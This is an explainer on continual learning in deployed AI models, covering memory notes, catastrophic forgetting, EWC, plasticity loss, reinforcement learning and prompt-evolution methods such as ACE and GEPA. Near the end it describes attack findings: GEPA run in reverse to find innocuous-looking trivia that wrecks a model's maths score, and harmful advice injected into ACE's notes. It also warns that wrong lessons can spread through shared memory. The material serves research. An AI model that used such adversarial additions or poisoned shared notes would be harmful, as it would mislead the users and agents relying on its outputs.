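# Continual learning in deployed AI models: test-time training, online reinforcement learning and their risks

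## What is missing when a deployed model stops learning?

Continual learning is lasting change in an AI system from experience it gains after release. Most AI models in use today do little of it. A company trains and tests a model, freezes its internal numbers and sells access to it, so those numbers are the same in the millionth conversation as in the first. People, by contrast, learn a job by doing it. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) called this difference a "huge bottleneck" on the way to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026) likewise says that current models cannot learn as humans do. How far that is true depends on what counts as learning.

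### How a model is trained and released

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many simple connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly activity in one unit affects another. Given some text, the network computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or word fragment), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The text the network can use at each step is its context. If the context is "The invoice is due on", the weights might produce a probability of 10% for "Friday".

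Training changes the weights. It starts from a loss, a single number for how wrong a prediction was. The usual loss for language is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that really came next. If that word was "Friday", a probability of 10% gives a loss of 2.3, and a probability of 50% gives 0.7. A gradient step works out, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

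θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for the list of slopes and η for the step size. A weight of 2.00 with a slope of 3 and a step size of 0.01 becomes 1.97.

Pretraining consists of a vast number of gradient steps on a huge body of text. Post-training then uses examples of good answers and people's ratings to turn the text predictor into an assistant, which answers a question where the raw predictor might have continued with another question. The gradient steps normally stop when the model is deployed, or released for use. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news site Transformer, points out that telling a chatbot it did well has no effect on its weights. This provides some safety, because hostile users could easily teach the model to be racist if every user's feedback changed the weights.

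Changing all the weights is expensive, so developers often keep the main model fixed and train an adapter, a small set of added weights. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), represents the change to a large table of weights as the product of two thin tables. Transformer compares it to a sticky note in a cookbook. A 4,096 by 4,096 table has about 16.8 million numbers, while a LoRA adapter of rank 8 for that table needs only 65,536.

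Post-training also uses reinforcement learning, which has its own vocabulary. A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions; for a language model, it is the set of probabilities that the model gives to possible answers. A reward is a score for the outcome, such as 1 if a program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. On-policy data are answers that the version now in training wrote itself. If Tuesday's model trains on answers from Monday's model, or from a human expert, the data are off-policy. KL divergence measures how far training has moved a policy:

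KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x))

Q is the old distribution over answers x, and P is the new one. If the old model approved a borderline invoice half the time and the new one approves it 55% of the time, the divergence is 0.005. If the new one approves it 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.37.

### One month in the same job

Suppose an accounts department hires a clerk and deploys a frozen model on the same Monday to do the same job. Both overpay an invoice from a supplier whose forms list the sales tax twice, and the manager explains the mistake. For the rest of the day both get it right, the clerk from memory and the model because the explanation is in its context. That context is lost when the session ends in the evening, so on Tuesday the model overpays again, while the clerk remembers to check the supplier's tax line.

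In the second week, an invoice comes from a different supplier that uses the same billing software. The clerk recognises the layout and looks for the same fault. In the third week, the firm raises the limit above which a director must sign, from £5,000 to £10,000. The clerk applies the new limit and, without being told to, takes the £7,000 invoices back out of the director's tray. By the end of the month, the clerk works faster and asks fewer questions. The model still reads faster than the clerk and probably knows more tax law, because those abilities came with its weights. But each evening it loses whatever it learned about this office, so it starts its last day knowing no more about the office than it did on its first.

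The obvious remedy is to save notes, and commercial assistants already do. *Transformer* likens them to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on himself. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measured what an agent, a model with software that lets it act, loses without such a record. It uses 20 text games with invented rules that the agent has to discover. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not, so knowledge from pretraining is little help. Each agent played five or ten rounds of a game with its weights fixed, and the researchers compared its scores in the first few and last few rounds. When they discarded each round's history before the next, the model Kimi K3 gained 0.3 points and Claude Opus 5 lost 5.1. When they put the full record of earlier rounds into the context, the same models gained 16.9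 and 11.4 points.

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, found the same pattern in simulated customer service for a bank. The agents attempted each of 97 tasks four times. Agents that could search the bank's policy documents but kept nothing between attempts did not improve. Claude Sonnet 5's average success rate was 39.7% with lessons saved from corrections and 24.8% without them. The researchers work for the company that makes the memory system they tested. The corrections also contained the verified solution to a task the agent would attempt again, so the gain is mostly evidence that the agent could remember solutions.

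### Four tests of human-style adaptation

Remembering is only part of what the clerk did. The month shows four abilities, and a system can have some of them without the rest:

- learning from few examples (one explanation of the tax fault was enough)
- retaining what was learned (the clerk still knew it on Tuesday)
- applying it to new cases (the second supplier)
- revising beliefs that have gone out of date (the signing limit, and what followed from it for the tray)

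Agents that keep records now come close to strong human players at learning from few examples, at least in text games. Li and colleagues had between 21 and 30 students play each of their games. The peak score of the best student in each game averaged 84.3, against 81.8 for the best agent, Claude Opus 5 running in the coding program Claude Code. This comparison favors the students because it picks the top scorer in each game after the fact; the top five students averaged 75.1. The students explored more, however. After a worse round, the top three reached a new personal best in the next one 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents. The blanket claim that current models cannot learn as people do looks too strong here, if the record counts as part of the system.

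A frozen model without notes does not retain what it learned, as seen when histories were discarded. With notes, the harder problem is often applying them. In half of the games, the characters, objects or layout changed every round while the underlying rule stayed the same. Li and colleagues ran some games both with and without these changes and compared the rates of improvement. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.90 points a round when the same situation repeated and by 2.23 when it changed. Claude Opus 5's rate fell less, from 4.10 to 3.51. Some agents that did badly had remembered which menu position worked and chose it again after the menu changed.

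*The Agent's First Day* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, 2026) tested a situation closer to the clerk's. Agents worked as "corporate interns" for a simulated day, got feedback and wrote down lessons, then faced the same types of task with new details on the second day. The notes did not help overall. GPT-4o's score fell from 0.42 to 0.36 and DeepSeek-R1's from 0.36 to 0.33, with small gains on the hard tasks. Both models are far behind current ones, so the scores are dated, but the reason for the failure is still worth knowing. A lesson about the step an agent missed on the first day was often irrelevant on the second, when it failed at a different step.

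*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests revision with 400 scenarios in which new evidence overturns something an agent has stored about a user. Models often went along with questions that assumed the old information was still true. They also struggled to recognize that one change should cancel related memories. An agent's own notes can make revision harder. In one of the games that Li and colleagues ran, an agent saw one combination of ingredients fail and wrote itself a rule against many others, including one that would have worked.

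A workplace benchmark, *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), tests several of these abilities together. Each of its 120 tasks is a series of five assignments in one job, and later assignments build on what the agent learned in earlier ones. The best system, which had frozen weights and saved notes, passed 47.7% of the 600 assignments and completed 23.3% of the tasks. The score does not measure learning alone, because an agent that fails one assignment is not given the later ones in that task, and an agent that remembers everything can still fail a difficult assignment.

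### Fast and slow memory in the brain

One influential theory holds that brains use two memories to add new knowledge to old. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, started from patients with damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep inside the brain. The best known, HM, lost much of his hippocampus to surgery. He kept his intellect and older memories but had a profound deficit in remembering anything that happened afterwards. A frozen model is similar, and *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* calls it a "brilliant amnesiac". If anything, the comparison understates the model's deficit, because patients with this kind of damage can still acquire skills through practice, such as tracing a figure seen in a mirror, and a frozen model cannot.

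According to the theory, the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, learns slowly and the hippocampus learns fast. *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* (Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland, 2016) gives the example of someone who meets a lion at a watering hole and has to learn from that one encounter. But the neocortex benefits from learning in small steps, because a single event is a poor sample of the world and the right strength for each connection depends on all the others. Making large changes to store the lion encounter quickly could damage what the network already knows about other animals, a problem known in machine learning as catastrophic forgetting.

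The hippocampus stores the event at once and later replays it to the neocortex, mixed with other experiences, and the neocortex changes slightly each time. This gradual transfer is called consolidation. Recordings from resting and sleeping rodents show replay running about 20 times faster than the original experience, and rats consolidate poorly when experimenters disrupt replay. The 1995 paper also drew on two rat studies in which damage to the hippocampus within a day of an experience left the animals performing at chance, while later damage did much less harm. The 2016 update made the division less strict, because the hippocampus can generalise to some extent and the neocortex can learn quickly when new information fits what it has already learned.

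In a deployed model, the context works somewhat like the fast memory and the weights like the slow one. According to Transformer, today's models have no equivalent of the hippocampus. Saved notes fill part of that gap, but a system with notes still lacks consolidation, the transfer of what it has stored into the weights.

### What counts as continual learning

Older research used the term for training a network on a changing stream of data, usually without free access to the earlier data, while preserving the network's earlier abilities. Learning in that sense happens in the weights. *Continual Learning Exam* has a broader formulation, which suits deployed systems better:

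(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

The model's weights after n updates are θₙ, and sₙ is everything the system stores outside them. The update procedure Uₙ takes θₙ, sₙ and new experience eₙ, and produces the next version of the system. If the weights are frozen but the system keeps notes, s changes but not θ. If neither changes, the system is not learning continually, however good the model is.

The change must outlast the session that produced it. Test-time training, which alters some weights while a model works on one input, therefore qualifies only if the system keeps the altered weights. Releasing a new model every few months does not qualify, because the model being replaced did not change while people used it. The definition does not require the change to be an improvement; the four tests are for judging that. Researchers dispute whether the weights must change or text alone can be enough,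 and the definition leaves this open.

A deployed system has five places where a lasting change can sit.

| Place | What the change could look like in the accounts office |
|---|---|
| Weights | After a nightly training run, the model checks tax lines without a reminder |
| Context | One session stays open all month, or Tuesday's session opens with a summary of Monday's |
| Memory bank | A searchable store has a note on each supplier's habits |
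| Surrounding software | The program that runs the model gains a step that compares the tax with the subtotal before payment |
| Tools | The model writes a small tax calculator and keeps it for later invoices |

The risk of such a change depends less on where it happens than on a few of its properties, each a matter of degree. One is how tightly the change is bounded, meaning how far it can move the system from the version the developer tested. A one-page note file that the model consults is tightly bounded. Nightly weight updates that build on one another, with no cap on the total change, are unbounded, and after enough of them the original safety test results may no longer hold for the model.

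A change is readable if a person can inspect it and see what the system has learned. The note "This supplier lists tax twice" is readable, but the same lesson stored as tiny shifts in ten million weights is not, nor is a memory bank that stores its entries as lists of numbers. Readable text can still have effects that its reader does not foresee, as with the agent whose rule about ingredients was too broad.

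Changes can also be private to one user or shared among many copies of a model. Tablan and colleagues tested a shared memory system, in which whatever one agent writes becomes available to every agent connected to the same memory. Lessons also carried over between different models. Mistral Large's success rate was 22 percentage points higher when it read notes that Claude Sonnet 5 had built up than when it had no notes. Wrong lessons in a shared memory can spread between agents and models in the same way.

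## Why does learning something new damage what a model already knows?

A nightly training run could store the accounts office's lessons in the model's weights, so the model would no longer need notes. But the weights that would store the sales tax lesson also support the model's grammar, its arithmetic and the safe behaviour that post-training added. Training on the new lesson changes these shared weights, and an ordinary gradient step does nothing to protect their other functions. The resulting loss of earlier abilities is called catastrophic forgetting.

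### One weight, two tasks

Suppose a network with a single weight, w, is trained on task A and then on task B alone. Task A has the loss (w − 1)², so training on it ends at w = 1 with a loss of 0. Task B has the loss (w + 1)², which is lowest at w = −1. At w = 1 the slope of B's loss is 4, so with a step size of 0.1 the first gradient step moves w to 0.6, and later steps move it towards −1, where the loss on B is 0 but the loss on A is 4. The loss on A rises because each step is calculated only from the slope of B's loss.

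One remedy is to add a penalty for moving away from w = 1 and minimise the total:

(w + 1)² + c(w − 1)²

The number c sets how much protecting A matters. The slope is zero at the minimum, so 2(w + 1) + 2c(w − 1) = 0, which gives w = (c − 1)/(c + 1). If c is 1, the best w is 0 and both tasks have a loss of 1. If c is 9, the best w is 0.8, and the loss is 0.04 on A and 3.24 on B. Protecting A raises the loss on B because the single weight w cannot equal both 1 and −1.

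Large networks have billions of weights, so some setting of them often works for both tasks. Suppose we add a second weight, v, that has no effect on A, and B's loss is now (w + v)². Training on A leaves w at 1 and v at 0. Plain training on B then moves both weights equally and stops at w = 0.5 and v = −0.5, where the loss on A is 0.25. Yet w = 1 and v = −1 would have been perfect for both tasks. To reach that solution, training has to keep w fixed and change only v.

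### Protecting the weights that matter

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) does this by estimating how much each weight matters to the old task. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, trained on task B with this loss:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*_A,i)²

L_B is the ordinary loss on B, θ*_A,i is the value of weight i at the end of training on A, and λ sets how much the old task counts. Fᵢ is the weight's importance, taken from the Fisher information, and measures how strongly the network's output probabilities on task A respond to a small change in that weight. Near a minimum of A's loss, Fᵢ equals the loss's curvature (second derivative). In the two-weight example the curvature is 2 for w and 0 for v, so the penalty becomes λ(w − 1)² and training finds the perfect solution. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty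 to a spring that ties each weight to its old value, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter more.

"Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks" first tested elastic weight consolidation (EWC) on recognising handwritten digits, where each new task scrambled the pixels in a different fixed way. With plain training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Penalising changes to every weight equally preserved the first task but left the network too little freedom to learn the second. With EWC, the network learned new tasks and retained the earlier ones. A harder test used a series of ten Atari video games, with each game's score capped at 1 for human-level play. Without EWC the total score stayed below 1, while agents with EWC learned to play several games. Those agents also had some weights reserved for each game and a short-term store of recent play, so their performance was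 not due to EWC alone.

EWC needs no old data during later training, which helps when that data is private, but there is little evidence of how well it works on large models. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication with the same title, confirmed the benefit and found that new learning was slightly worse, but they again used handwritten digits. Estimating how important each weight is also requires extra gradient calculations and more stored numbers per weight. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that this added computation and storage makes such methods hard to scale to the way companies train large models.

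### Replaying old data, or keeping lessons apart

Replay mixes old examples into the new training data, much as the hippocampus mixes a new memory with other experiences. In the two-weight example, training on A and B together finds w = 1 and v = −1 without any estimate of importance. Replay needs more storage and computing time with every task, because the set of old examples keeps growing. A modern language model also goes through several kinds of training, and the replayed data has to represent all of them.

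Language models can generate text that resembles their training data, so less of the old data has to be stored. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that replaying pretraining data greatly reduces forgetting. Penalising KL divergence on the replayed text, which keeps the model's predictions there close to the old ones, worked better than the usual next-token loss. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) combined a KL penalty with replay of a stand-in for the old data. The model learned the new task as well as with standard LoRA training and forgot, on average, less than a seventh as much. A penalty ten times stronger almost eliminated forgetting but slightly reduced what the model learned.

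A developer can also give each task its own adapter and leave the main model fixed. In the one-weight case, w stays at 1 for A, and B's adapter adds −2 when someone needs B. Removing the adapter restores A exactly. This guarantee holds only while the adapters stay separate, which means the system must pick the right adapter for each request and can't use what one adapter has learned when another is loaded. If a single adapter is trained on each task in turn, the tasks share its weights and forgetting returns.

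### Losing the ability to learn

Forgetting harms performance on old tasks, but long training can also make a network worse at learning new ones, a separate failure known as loss of plasticity. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) demonstrated it in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* with a long series of image-sorting tasks. They paired up 1,000 kinds of object from the ImageNet collection, so that one task might be to tell cats from houses and the next to tell stop signs from school buses. For each pair, the network trained on 1,200 images and was then tested on 200 new ones. The tasks did not get harder, and each test covered only the current pair, so a falling score meant that the network was getting worse at learning.

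Networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, the accuracy of networks given standard training was close to or below that of a linear network, at every step size. A linear network has no hidden layers and can learn only simple distinctions.

In a second experiment, a network learned 100 kinds of image, five at a time, and kept practising the old ones. Dohare and colleagues compared it at each stage with a new network trained from scratch on the same images. The experienced network did better at first, but its relative accuracy began to fall after 40 kinds, and it finished 5% less accurate than the new one. The damage was worst in reinforcement learning. A simulated four-legged robot improved at walking for about 3 million steps, then its performance collapsed. After 20 million steps it failed every attempt, even though the floor had not changed. In reinforcement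 learning the agent's own behaviour changes the data it learns from, so training can become unstable even when the environment stays the same.

Inside the failing networks, many units had gone dormant, meaning they were almost never active, and others had become near-copies of each other. Continual backpropagation, the remedy that Dohare and colleagues propose, restarts the least useful units as training goes on. It keeps a running score of each unit's usefulness:

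u ← 0.99u + 0.01 |h| Σ|w_out|

Here h is the unit's current output and Σ|w_out| is the total strength of its outgoing connections. A unit that rarely fires, or that later units barely use, scores low. The algorithm gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the new unit does not disturb the network before it has learned something. New units are exempt from replacement for a while. In the 100-kind experiment, the algorithm replaced only about one of the last layer's 512 units every 200 updates.

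That removed the accuracy gap entirely. Combined with a small penalty on large weights, it also kept the robot improving for the full 50 million steps. The weight penalty alone also preserved plasticity in the paired-image test, but it worked less well for the robot.

### Why reinforcement learning tends to forget less

How much a model forgets also depends on where its training answers come from. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce answers from another source, often a person or a stronger model. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared it with reinforcement learning, where the model trains on its own attempts. They taught language models mathematics, science questions and software tool use, and taught a robot model to pick up a can. For each task, they trained dozens of versions with different settings, then measured the new skill and unrelated older ones.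 With reinforcement learning, older abilities barely changed as the new skill improved. With supervised fine-tuning, models reached similar scores on the new task only by losing older abilities, and in mathematics even small gains came with substantial losses.

Their explanation starts from the observation that a task usually has many good solutions, some much closer than others to what the model already does. They built a small example in which a network is shown a handwritten digit and may answer with any digit of the same parity, so any even label is correct for a picture of a 4. Suppose the network starts by giving each of the five even labels a probability of 16% and each odd label 4%. Reinforcement learning can succeed by dropping the odd labels and giving each even label 20%, which is a KL divergence of only 0.22 from the starting point. A supervised data set might instead label every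 even digit "0". A network that learns to answer "0" for every even digit is also always correct on them, but its divergence is 1.83.

The more a network's answers on the new task had diverged from its original ones, the more it had forgotten of a separate task, recognising clothes. This divergence, measured as KL divergence, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in this toy setting and 71% in the language models. Averaging over the old model's answers worked best, though averaging over the new model's also worked well in the toy setting. The distance the weights had moved predicted forgetting much less well, even when weighted by Fisher importance as in EWC (58%).

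Reinforcement learning seems to limit forgetting mainly because it uses on-policy data, meaning the model's own answers. Training only on the model's own correct answers, with no penalty for wrong ones, did about as well as full reinforcement learning. Training on other models' right and wrong answers caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. In the digit task, Shenfeld and colleagues also calculated the set of correct labels closest to the network's original answers, and supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

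Some later results make reinforcement learning look less safe. Luo and colleagues trained vision-language models on five recent tasks in a row, including navigation and financial charts, and found catastrophic forgetting with both methods. They argue that earlier tests used tasks that were old or too similar to one another. They also object to measuring KL divergence on the new task, because a model's answers could change little on a new task, such as invoice questions, and a great deal on an old one, such as medical questions. Their proof that a small divergence limits forgetting applies only when the divergence is measured on the old tasks. By contrast, *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found little forgetting when large robot models learned a series of tasks by plain reinforcement learning.

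KL divergence also has a mixed record as a warning sign of forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that KL divergence rose with forgetting on one data set but often fell as forgetting increased on another, though each comparison had only six data points. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026), it tracked forgetting for one training method but was not associated with forgetting for reinforcement learning. KL divergence is useful for comparing training runs, but a low value on the new task does not show that old abilities are intact.

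Staying close to the old model also limits what reinforcement learning can teach. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that reinforcement learning preserved more of a model's internal circuits than supervised fine-tuning but taught the new task more slowly. A model also can't be rewarded for a right answer it never produces, which is a serious problem when teaching it new facts.

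### Changing only a few memory slots

For facts, another option is to change far fewer weights. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) uses a model in which one layer is a table of a million memory slots. For each token, the model does four separate lookups and reads only the 32 best matches from each. Training every slot that the model reads for a new fact still causes forgetting, because some slots are also used for general purposes such as handling grammar.

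The method therefore ranks slots by how specific they are to the new material. A slot's score is its share of all reads in the current batch of training text, multiplied by

log((N + 1)/(n + 1))

where N is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text and n is the number of those that also read the slot. Lin and colleagues used 1,000 sample batches. A slot that takes 1% of the current reads and appears in none of the samples scores 0.069. A slot that appears in all 1,000 scores 0, however heavily the new fact uses it. Training then changes only the top 500 slots and leaves the rest of the model alone.

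"Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning" taught models 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, with several rewordings of each, and then tested them on a separate set of general questions. Scores on those questions fell by 89% after full fine-tuning and by 71% with LoRA, but by only 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning, which taught the new facts at least as well. Each method used the optimiser (the rule that turns slopes into weight changes) that suited it best, but sparse memory fine-tuning still caused less forgetting when all of them used the same one.

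A developer must build the memory table into the model, and Lin and colleagues did so before pretraining. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added memory layers to already pretrained models and again found little forgetting, while full fine-tuning badly damaged mathematical reasoning. Both papers mainly test models on factual questions, which a system could also answer by looking up a document. Lin and colleagues hope to extend the method to skills such as coding, where lookup is less useful.

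### Reciting a fact and using it

A model that repeats a new fact has not necessarily learned to use it. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?*, O'Neill (2026) wrote invented facts into Qwen3 models one at a time, including that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. A model might state this correctly when asked about Zorvathine's unusual property, yet fail to work out that a solid Zorvathine container could not hold liquid nitrogen because the cold would melt it.

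O'Neill graded each answer twice, first leniently, giving credit for stating a fact from which the right conclusion follows, and then strictly, requiring the conclusion itself. The gap between the two grades shows how often a model states the fact without drawing the conclusion. Training only on the sentence stating the fact left a gap of 27.4 percentage points. Training on many differently worded questions about the fact cut the gap to 5.4 points, although none of the training examples drew a conclusion. *Writability and the Pathway* (2026) makes a similar point about facts written into memory tables: a model that completes a trained sentence may still fail when a question words the fact differently.

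Broader training also helped models retain earlier facts. After twenty writes, models trained on bare sentences correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts, while models trained on paraphrases, worked examples and contrasts for each fact correctly answered 46%. In a run of 100 writes, accuracy with the broader training levelled off at 25–28%.

How the model learned the later facts accounted for most of the difference in retention. O'Neill varied the training for the early and later facts independently and found that broad training on the later facts raised retention of the early ones by 37.6 points. How the model had learned the early facts made no detectable difference. But bare-sentence training also made the models much worse at answering questions that supplied the fact in the context, so some of the apparent forgetting is more general damage to the model.

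The weights still held traces of the forgotten facts. Training on a sentence raises the probability that the model assigns to it. For facts that the model got wrong on every question, 57–67% of that rise remained, measured on a logarithmic scale and corrected for general drift. When models were trained on bare sentences, 70% of their wrong answers contained the most recently learned fact. Even before later writes interfered, models had trouble combining facts stored in their weights. They correctly answered 32% of questions that needed two written facts, compared with 91% when both facts were in the context.

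Several remedies protected general abilities better than they protected the facts. One was self-distillation, which trains the model to answer without a fact in its context the way a teacher copy answers with it. With the original model as a fixed teacher, general ability was intact after twenty writes and the model kept 54% of the earlier facts. When the teacher was the latest updated model, its errors built up, general ability fell by 31 points and retention was 21%. When the model was trained on bare sentences, adding a KL penalty cut the loss of general ability from 66 points to 5 and raised retention from 1% to 36%. The model's measured divergence from the original stayed high throughout, which is further evidence that KL divergence does not fully explain forgetting.

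Retraining a fresh copy of the original model on all the facts every twenty writes restored general ability but not access to the facts. O'Neill concludes that facts that must last or be used together should go in the context. The experiments support this well for isolated facts in these models, but they did not test skills, and the frozen-teacher result suggests that better training could still narrow the gap.

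### How small and short the tests were

Much of the evidence for these remedies comes from models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, or from short sequences of lessons.

| Remedy | Largest model tested | Longest sequence |
|---|---|---|
| EWC (Kirkpatrick and colleagues) | Small networks for digits and video games | Ten games, with repeat visits |
| Continual backpropagation (Dohare and colleagues) | 18-layer image network | 5,000 image tasks |
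| On-policy reinforcement learning (Shenfeld and colleagues) | Language model with 3 billion weights; robot model with 7 billion | One new task |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning (Lin and colleagues) | 1.3 billion weights | 1,000 facts, or 1,824 passages of text |
| Broad training data (O'Neill) | 8 billion weights for single facts; 4 billion for sequences | 100 facts |
| Self-distillation from a fixed teacher (O'Neill) | 4 billion weights | 20 facts |

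Making a model larger may not be enough to solve the problem. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their supervised training on science with models of 3, 7 and 14 billion weights and found the same trade-off between new and old abilities at each size.

The length of the tests matters most for plasticity. In one set of O'Neill's experiments, models learned the twentieth fact as reliably as the first. But Dohare and colleagues found that plasticity loss may not appear over a small number of tasks, so a language model that still learns well after 20 updates could learn poorly after 2,000.

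## How far can a model adapt through notes and context alone?

A system that stores its lessons as text avoids forgetting and loss of plasticity because its weights never change. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey of the field, counts this as continual learning, along with abilities that build up in a model's harness, the software around it. Researchers disagree about how much of a job a model can learn this way.

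### How text changes what a fixed model does

In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, recalled giving an early language model a list of houses with their sizes and prices. The model had never seen the list before, but it continued the pattern, in effect fitting a rough line through the data. Researchers call this in-context learning. Every layer of the model computes a set of numbers for each token in the context, and the model uses these numbers to process later tokens. The stored numbers, called the KV cache, last only as long as the context.

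Useful text can reach the context in four common ways. A user can paste in worked examples, such as three old bug reports with their fixes. Software can search a store of records and add those that match the task (retrieval). The model can write a memory file at the end of one session and read it at the start of the next. When a long session fills the context, the model can write a summary and continue from that (compaction).

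Suppose a coding agent maintains the booking website of a London hotel, and a booking for 1 July shows up as 30 June. The agent first changes the calendar page, which breaks two tests, and then finds the cause. The database stores times in UTC, and London is an hour ahead of UTC in summer, so the database records midnight on 1 July as 11 pm on 30 June. The agent converts the time before reading the date, and the tests pass. It then adds a line to its memory file: "The database stores times in UTC. Convert to London time before reading a date." It describes the failed attempt in a longer document and notes where to find that document.

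On Thursday, the manager asks for a report of bookings by month. The agent has the memory file in its context, so it converts the times and counts the 1 July bookings in the right month. The lesson carried over to a new task because the note gave the cause of the bug. A note to add an hour on the calendar page would not have helped with the report, and would have been wrong in winter. The note could be short because the model had already learned what UTC is in pretraining.

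### ACE: editing a playbook line by line

A model that maintains its memory file by rewriting the whole file after each task can lose most of its notes in a single rewrite and perform worse as a result. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) call this context collapse in *Agentic Context Engineering*. They followed an agent on AppWorld, a test in which agents write code to operate simulated apps such as email. After 60 steps, its notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and its accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it achieved with no notes.

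Their alternative, ACE, keeps a playbook of separate short entries. Each entry has an identifier and two counters, for how often it helped and how often it did harm. One cycle has four steps:

1. The Generator attempts a task with the playbook in its context and marks which entries were useful or misleading.
2. The Reflector reads the record of the attempt, including any error messages, and extracts lessons.
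3. The Curator turns the lessons into a few new entries.
4. Ordinary code, with no language model involved, adds the new entries, updates the counters and removes entries that nearly duplicate others.

The three roles can use the same model with different instructions. In the hotel example, Monday's cycle would add the entry about UTC, and Thursday's would raise that entry's "helpful" counter by one. No step rewrites the whole playbook, so early lessons can't be lost in a later summary.

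*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) describes the edits as add, keep and drop operations. Dropping seems to be the least developed of the three. *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026) reports that ACE's released code only adds entries and does not prune them effectively, so the study capped the playbook at 100 entries to keep it from growing too long.

ACE also depends on good feedback. A failed software test shows the Reflector that something went wrong, but many jobs give no such signal. When Zhang and colleagues withheld the correct answers in a financial labelling task, the notes that ACE built up during the test made the model slightly worse. ACE tolerates occasional bad lessons better. When the researchers prompted the Reflector to write harmful advice at every fifth step, accuracy was still 5.4 points above that of the model without notes, though harmful advice at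 every step brought it 4 points below.

### GEPA: rewriting prompts and keeping the best

A prompt is the set of instructions that a model receives along with its task. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, improve prompts by a process modelled on evolution. The developer supplies a simple starting prompt, some practice tasks and a program that scores each attempt and returns written feedback, such as a compiler's error messages. GEPA then repeats these steps:

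1. Pick a parent prompt from the pool of candidates.
2. Run it on a small batch of tasks, and record the model's reasoning, its tool calls and the feedback.
3. Show this record to a language model, which works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
4. Run the new prompt on the same batch. If it scores higher than its parent, add it to the pool and score it on a separate set of selection tasks.

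GEPA picks each parent prompt from those with the top score on at least one selection task, favouring those that lead on more tasks. If it picked parents by their average score, it could use the whole budget on small variations of one idea. When the budget runs out, it returns the prompt with the best average on the selection tasks.

| Prompt | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average | Chance of being the next parent |
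|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.43 | 1/3 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.53 | 2/3 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0 |

In this invented example, C has the highest average score but isn't the best on any task. A and B may each contain a trick that C lacks, so GEPA develops them further. If neither leads to anything better than C, GEPA returns C.

One prompt that Agrawal and colleagues improved was for a system that answers questions by searching twice. The original only instructed the model to produce a search query from the question and a summary of the first results. The improved version instructed it to search for whatever the first search had missed. For example, if the summary gave the population of a small parish but the question was about the wider region, the query should name the region.

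GEPA needs tasks it can repeat and score. It used about 1,800 to 7,100 attempts per benchmark with one small model, whereas the hotel's agent encountered its date bug once. GEPA is therefore better suited to preparing an agent for a known type of task than to learning from each day's work. Letta's *Continual Learning in Token Space* (2025), from a company that builds memory software for agents, likewise describes such methods as useful for a single task but insufficient for learning over months and years. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* found that both GEPA and ACE adapted quickly to new material but did worse on later tasks.

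### How notes fail

Models sometimes bring up stored notes where they are irrelevant. *When Memories Get Good*, a 2026 essay on what its author calls prosaic continual learning, says that ChatGPT has saved many irrelevant memories. In the author's experience, Kimi K2.5 mentions notes where they don't belong, while Claude ignores irrelevant ones.

Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to search for harmless-looking additions to a prompt that would lower a model's score. Adding trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins cut GPT-5 Mini's score on a mathematics contest from 76% to 10%. The model mostly copied the answer placeholder instead of giving an answer. An ordinary irrelevant memory should do far less harm, since this text was chosen specifically to lower the score.

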